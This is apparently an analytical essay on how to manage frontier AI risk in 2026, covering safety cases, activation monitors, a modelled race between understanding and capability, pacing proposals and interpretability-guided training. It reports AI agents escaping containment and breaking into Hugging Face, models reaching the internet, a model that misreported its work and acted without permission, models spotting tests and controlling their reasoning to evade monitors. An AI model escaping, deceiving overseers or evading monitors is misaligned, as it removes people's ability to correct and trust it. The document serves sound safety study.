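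For AI developers to learn in the same way, they have to survive a failure, notice it, and find its cause. The next system must also be similar enough for the lesson to apply. The break-in at Hugging Face was easily survivable, but its victim had no part in the experiment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that it was as if a new aeroplane had crashed during a test flight and landed on people who weren't even passengers.

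OpenAI has since become much better at noticing such failures. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the records of the incident through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September, when another model in training found a way onto the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

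Finding the cause is harder. After OpenAI described an earlier set of incidents, TheZvi wrote in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (July 2026) that learning from failures can work if it uncovers the underlying problem, but that a company that only patches each symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". The September escape suggests that faster alarms had not removed whatever leads models to try to escape. The science of AI cognition might show what the escapes have in common, which better containment and alarms cannot do.

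The comparison with boilers and aspirin may be weakest in assuming that one system resembles the next. AI models become more capable with each generation, and they can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that evidence which established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Models also now help to build their successors. A model that falsified a few experimental results could cause a failure that nobody noticed, so nobody would learn from it.

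Trial and error is therefore a reasonable way to manage AI as long as people can detect a failing system and switch it off. If capabilities grow gradually, that could remain possible for many generations of models. It stops being possible with the first system that can prevent people from correcting it. Experience with steam engines and aspirin doesn't show how to manage such a system, and developers may not be able to tell beforehand which system it will be.

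### What a safety case would need from inside the model

A developer who believes the next model is still safe to learn from should be able to explain why. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers do this with a safety case, a method that other dangerous industries already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The burden of proof is on the developer, who must do more than show that tests found nothing wrong.

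OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines published in September 2026, would require structured safety documentation before any leading-edge reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, making the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to achieve. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports two details that matter for interpretability. Under the guidelines, developers should block a run if the model recognises tests more often than a set limit. They should also hide the chain of thought from automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it.

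By the time *Managing frontier AI risk* came out on 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before staff could start using a research model, and again before public release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure that a model is aligned, the safety case relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Once people give the model access to real systems, the case can rely less on isolation and has to rely more on alignment.

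We can show that a model cannot escape with little or no evidence about its internal workings. OpenAI tests this by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they are not supposed to reach. If they fail, that is good evidence that models of similar ability cannot escape either, provided they were really trying.

The claim that monitoring would catch a problem already depends on internal evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers examine a model's activations at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors. A safety case would have to state how often these monitors miss something, which is difficult to establish.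 The replay of the Hugging Face incident provides one success. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California, which is suing OpenAI, counts 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

Suppose that a monitor catches n out of n incidents, and that these are a fair sample of the incidents it will face in future. The lowest detection rate r that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is given by

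rⁿ = 0.05

With one incident, r is 5%, and with 80 it is about 96%. The monitor would have to catch about 3,000 incidents in a row to show that it catches at least 99.9%, the standard Nanda suggests. We should not want that many real incidents, so most would have to be planted, which raises the same doubt as planted aims do in audits.

The hardest part of the argument is showing that a model would not work against its developers even if it could. In November, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to help examine questions like this. TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the plans of one of them, Apollo Research, which is placing a team of six inside the company for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that people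 could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about detection supports the others. Finding no subversion in tests or months of internal use is much weaker evidence if a model could plan it without leaving a trace. To establish the claim about detection, researchers would need to show that serious planning always appears either in the chain of thought or in activations they can read. They would have to check this on models that had tried to hide their planning, and keep the readings out of training. They would also have to account for whatever their tools leave unexplained.

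No one can do all of this yet, but OpenAI has made the ability to monitor models central to its proposals for the industry. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company called for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. To cross the first, they would have to show that they can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough.

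Developers need much less evidence to stop than to continue. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. TheZvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* recounts that the model was less honest with users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could make that decision without knowing what was happening inside the model. If GPT-6.1 Astra had passed every test, someone would still have had to show that it hadn't passed just because it recognised it was being tested.

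## Can the science be speeded up without raising the danger?

Trial and error stops working once a system can prevent people from correcting it, so it matters whether researchers understand such a system before someone builds it. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what could change which comes first.

Suppose that good enough understanding arrives at random, at an average rate of u per decade, and dangerously capable AI arrives at a rate of c. The chance that understanding comes first is

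P = u / (u + c)

If u is 1 and c is 3, understanding takes ten years on average, dangerous capability takes a little over three, and P is 25%. Doubling u raises P to 40%, and so does halving c. Doubling both u and c leaves P at 25% and halves both average times.

The science may also make AI more capable, because people can use what they learn about one model to build a better one. If each unit of u adds k to c, the formula becomes

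P = u / (u + c₀ + ku)

where c₀ is the rate without that help. However fast the science goes, P can never exceed 1/(1 + k), which is 50% if k is 1 and 25% if k is 3. More research still improves the odds, but it costs time. With c₀ at 3 and k at 1, doubling u from 1 to 2 raises P from 20% to 29% and cuts the average wait for dangerous AI from 2.5 years to 2.

The model assumes that the rates stay constant, that chance affects each side separately, that understanding and danger each arrive all at once, and that understanding prevents the catastrophe if it comes first. Its least realistic assumption is that progress never accumulates, so a field that has worked for nine years is no closer to finishing than one that started yesterday. If each side instead had to complete five steps, at the same rates per step, P would be 5% with u at 1 and c at 3, and doubling u or halving c would raise it to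 27%. Speeding up the science could therefore matter more than the simple formula suggests.

### AI agents as researchers

Having AI do more of the research may be the quickest way to raise u. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* reports promising results from agents that do this work, and Cammarata relied on them to study neurons. But in OpenAI's post about loss, Pachocki predicts that AI will probably not contribute to alignment and monitoring fast enough to make it safe to use everything it could contribute to pre-training. One likely reason is that an agent testing a new pre-training method can check whether the loss falls, while researchers have no agreed way to score whether an explanation of a model is correct.

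People can check some of what the agents produce. Suppose agents label 300,000 neurons, about as many as GPT-2 XL has, and people test a random 300 of the labels. If 15 are wrong, the overall error rate is probably between 3% and 8%. That estimate is good enough for many purposes, but the test would probably miss rare errors, including ones that matter a great deal. If ten mislabelled neurons carried a dangerous tendency, the sample would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them.

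Other agents can test every label by using it to predict activations, as Tigges and colleagues did. Claims about what a whole model is trying to do are harder to check, because nobody has a list of correct answers to compare them with. The agents checking the research may also make the same mistakes as the agents doing it if both are versions of the same model.

These limits affect Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. Nobody knows what share of real problems its internal checks detect, and in AuditBench the auditing agent often missed even planted ones. That agent ran on a small model without the newest methods, but the goal still looks a long way off with about a year left.

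### Staff, money and access

Goodfire guessed in an essay from about 2025 that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked full-time on interpretability. A single company could raise that number considerably. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Together they could be about as numerous as the whole interpretability field was when Goodfire made its guess, though few of them may do interpretability research.

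Moving an engineer from capabilities to safety also changes both c and u in the model. If a tenth of the work behind c moved over, c would fall from 3 to 2.7. If half of that work was useful for understanding, u would rise. Nobody knows by how much, but u is so small to begin with that its proportional change could be much larger than c's.

Businesses may pay for some of the research. In 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups and would try to use the science commercially, especially where customers value an explanation. For example, some lenders cannot use an opaque model to assess mortgages because the law requires them to explain their decisions. Such customers could provide far more money than charities do, but a bank that wants to know why a model refused a loan has little reason to pay for a search for hidden aims.

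Governments have a stronger reason to fund that search. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA. It noted that unpredictable AI is hard to use where lives are at stake. But the plan included no budget for the programme, and its main purpose was to speed up American AI, so as a whole it may have raised c more than u.

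Outside researchers also need access to the strongest models, which companies keep to themselves. Much interpretability work doesn't require huge amounts of computing, as Amodei pointed out in the same essay, and academics can do it on open models. But an open model may not have the behaviour that most needs explaining. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Such access could also help with the close study of interacting agents that Horvitz and West want.

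### How quickly are capabilities improving?

The best public data on c are OpenAI's loss figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 of the company's models for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of 0.76. Going from there to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

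The new trend covers less than a year, so it could easily change. According to thezvi, the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has little test data. Thezvi doubts that this explains the result. OpenAI says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. If that contribution grows, the rate over the next few years may be higher than it is now.

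Anthropic's capabilities have also advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate comes from METR's study inside the company, which thezvi describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase. In the race model, doubling c from 3 to 6 would cut P from 25% to 14%. A 1.3-fold increase in c would cut it to 20%, and a threefold increase to 10%. If AI had also doubled the speed of the science of cognition, P would still be 25%.

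METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Readers cannot check much of that finding, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report.

Forecasters have shortened their estimates accordingly. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. The group put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Forecasts have differed a lot even within the year. A simple model from February by Thomas Kwa, included in METR's *Notes*, predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032.

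Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. Real work is messier. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. At OpenAI, the length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. METR similarly found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a widely used programming test.

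Naam makes a good case against predicting dates directly from a benchmark chart. But METR measured the doubling at Anthropic, and his data come mostly from other companies. AI can also speed up research a great deal without finishing long projects alone. For example, an AI that needs help every hour could still let an engineer finish a day's work in a morning.

What researchers should study depends on whether they have until 2027 or 2032. With one year left, they would do best to improve tools that already work on commercial models, such as probes. With six years, a student could start and finish a doctorate on a general theory and still have time to use the result.

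### Proposals to slow down

In 2025, Amodei compared AI to a bus that nobody can stop but people can steer. By September 2026, he was saying "We must slow the pace". One reason is that since about the summer, AI has helped to build its successors much faster. The other is the break-in at Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

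Amodei also thinks extra time has become more valuable. He thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 would have been pointless, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act independently in any serious way, so studying them for these risks would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models show the behaviour that worries people, and he believes even one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk.

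As a rough estimate from the race model, P would rise from 25% to 32% if all dangerous development stopped for a year and the science continued at its usual rate. A two-year stop would raise P to 39%, nearly as much as permanently doubling u would. Both figures would be higher if companies moved their idle capability researchers to the science of cognition.

Actual pauses have been much shorter. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks before releasing it to some users, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models after a model reached the live internet. It used these pauses mostly to repair its safeguards. Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though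 UA.News notes that its smaller research projects continued. If every developer had stopped for six weeks, P would have risen to only about 26%.

Longer delays would need agreement between companies, or laws. Amodei wants developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits first, followed by an attempt to include authoritarian governments. He thinks some of this would need government support, because competition law can forbid rival companies from coordinating. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within a day that the industry should slow down, and promised to admit outside evaluators too. The next day, he added that companies could begin without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people.

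Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that voluntary delays mean much, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start pre-training and when it will start. It also doubts Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research that makes later models more capable, because work on alignment, security and safety is exempt and Anthropic decides what counts. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

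In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the companies set the pace. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and a slowdown could benefit whichever company is ahead. That is a good reason for outsiders to write and enforce the rules, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger. According to Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores has also accused OpenAI of trying to weaken state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Amodei and his critics disagree less about the need for outside rules than it may seem, since by November he was writing that only a law could make every company comply.

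### A speed limit tied to understanding

OpenAI's proposal goes further than a fixed delay. Developers would agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. If every developer kept the promise and the milestone was the right one, c would be zero until people understood AI well enough, so there would be no race to lose.

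Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared limits but argues that basing them on loss has drawbacks. One drawback is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures from his post for four OpenAI models, with their scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses.

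| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure, or respond to a limit on pre-training by relying more on reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning could make models behave worse, because models trained with badly designed rewards learn to pursue high scores.

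He would instead combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI speeds up research, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one. A combination would be harder to cheat but also harder to agree on, since each company could argue for the measures that make it look safest. OpenAI's plan already allows for measurements besides loss, so the two companies mainly need to agree on which ones should count.

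Neither company has yet solved the harder problem of defining the milestone. Loss can be calculated with a formula, but "able to understand and monitor AI" could mean anything from having a probe that catches known kinds of cheating to having the theory of cognition that Soares wants.

### Does understanding make AI more capable first?

Soares's objection to speeding up the science concerns k. He expects a detailed look inside today's models to reveal a mess of accidents and workarounds. Anyone who untangles it to give a system the right aims will also see where the system wastes effort or makes mistakes, and those faults will probably be easier to fix than its aims. He therefore expects large gains in capability to come before large gains in alignment. Someone nearby can then use the early results to build a stronger system, so alignment keeps having to catch up. He likewise expects AI systems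 that help with research to be useful for capabilities long before they are useful for alignment.

One reply is that making a network more efficient requires a different kind of understanding from making it behave well in new situations. The first requires detailed knowledge of the network's calculations and a better way to do them, while the second might require only broad facts about how training shapes its behaviour. Soares would answer that nobody has such broad facts for a system more capable than people, and that studying the details may be the only way to get them.

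Research on AI cognition has contributed to capability gains in a few documented cases. In 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues designed H3, a new component for language models, partly by testing designs on the copying task that induction circuits perform. A small model that combined H3 with two ordinary attention layers predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size. A company could also use Boppana and colleagues' probe to stop a model's reasoning early and use the computing power saved to run more copies of the model.

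These gains are small next to those that came without much understanding. OpenAI did not mention interpretability when it explained the sharp fall in its loss. Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers, the models that researchers have made easiest to read, are less capable than ordinary models of the same size. So far the evidence points to a low k. It is weaker evidence about the future, because Soares expects the gains to come from a much deeper understanding than anyone has now, and companies have little reason to publish their most profitable results.

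In the race model, a new project lowers P only if the amount it adds to c is more than c/u times the amount it adds to u. If u is 1 and c is 3, a project that adds 0.1 to u can add up to 0.3 to c without lowering P. Research in a field that is far behind can therefore add more to c for each unit it adds to u than research in a field that has almost caught up, as long as people accept that dangerous AI will arrive sooner.

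Projects also differ a great deal in how much they advance AI capabilities. A probe that detects requests for help with a crime won't make the next model more capable, but a method for controlling what a model learns probably will.

### Goodfire's plan to guide training

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes a method of the second kind. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. Goodfire wants to use interpretability to see what a model would learn from each example and to choose which lessons the model keeps.

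The essay's example is a text that does simple mathematics in the style of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at mathematics but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire calculates how the training step would strengthen each sparse autoencoder feature, which separates the mathematics from the pirate talk. A developer could then keep only the mathematics. Deleting the pirate direction from the training step doesn't work, because the model learns the style another way, but Goodfire reports that other algorithms succeed. In the long run, a language model with a set of written principles could monitor the training and select what to keep from every example.

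If Goodfire's methods worked on serious problems, they could prevent emergent misalignment. A developer might teach a model the coding skill in a set of examples without also teaching it what the examples imply about the character of the person who wrote them. Nadaf's method could not separate the two. So far, Goodfire's methods handle only fairly simple behaviours and small circuits.

As with Amodei's scan, training a model against an internal monitor can make the monitor less reliable. Goodfire agrees that crude versions of this training have the problem but says better ones can avoid it. In its work on hallucinations, or invented facts, it used a probe on a frozen copy of the model to provide rewards. After billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This result is encouraging for hallucinations but leaves open whether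 a probe for deception would also keep working, and researchers have far fewer confirmed examples of deception to test one on.

Goodfire also suggests using different tools for training and for testing, which would keep Amodei's scan independent. The training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while a developer can test a finished model slowly and thoroughly. Goodfire concedes that the tools may not be different enough, since the most successful ones rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts. If Cammarata is right that researchers can study neurons directly, doing so might provide a more independent check than using a second kind of autoencoder.

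The plan also shows why k is hard to keep at zero. Goodfire expects the same method to help with alignment and to let models learn more from less data, with "a dramatically better return to scale". A developer could use that improvement to build a safer model or a more powerful one, and a company under competitive pressure might choose the more powerful one. Goodfire says it isn't trying to create self-improving superintelligence and wants to learn from models that already surpass people at single scientific tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. But once it publishes or sells a method, it can't control how other developers use it.

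### False reassurance

People might believe they understand a system when they don't, and then take risks they would otherwise have avoided. This could happen even if the science added nothing to capabilities. The race model omits this danger because it assumes that everyone can tell when a system is understood.

For the hardest group of models in AuditBench, a clean audit would lower the chance of a hidden aim only from 10% to 8%. If a company would let an unaudited model run ten important systems but lets one that has passed the audit run twenty, the average number of important systems run by a model with a hidden aim rises from 1 to 1.6. The danger increases because of how the company reacts to the audit, even though the audit's information is accurate.

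A test can also become less informative without anyone noticing. METR had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability, and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two apart. Often the model notices that the setting looks fake, or that someone has planted a tempting chance to misbehave. In Kaplan's figures, as reported by IT之家, the average score for misaligned behaviour falls from 3.19 for the small Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Larger models therefore seem to behave better, but Kaplan cautions that models have also become more aware of tests, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explains the drop.

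The same could happen to the chain of thought. METR reports that four models became better at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning after a small amount of extra training, and their average success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The rate is still low, but Kaplan says that Mythos 5.1 is better at such control than earlier Claude models. Pachocki expects today's main auditing methods to get worse as loss falls further. A developer who reached a monitoring milestone in 2027 might therefore have to reach it again with the next model.

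Commercial pressure makes reassuring results more tempting. Thezvi believes that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, and argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe careful management can make the risks very small, because nothing else would justify building the technology. An outside evaluator has less at stake in a clean result, which is a good reason to give evaluators the access that Amodei and Altman have promised.

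A stricter safeguard would allow evidence from inside a model to stop a release but never to justify one by itself. Mistaken reassurance would then do much less harm. But OpenAI's proposed limit requires evidence in favor of continuing, since developers could cross it only after someone had shown that they understood their models well enough.
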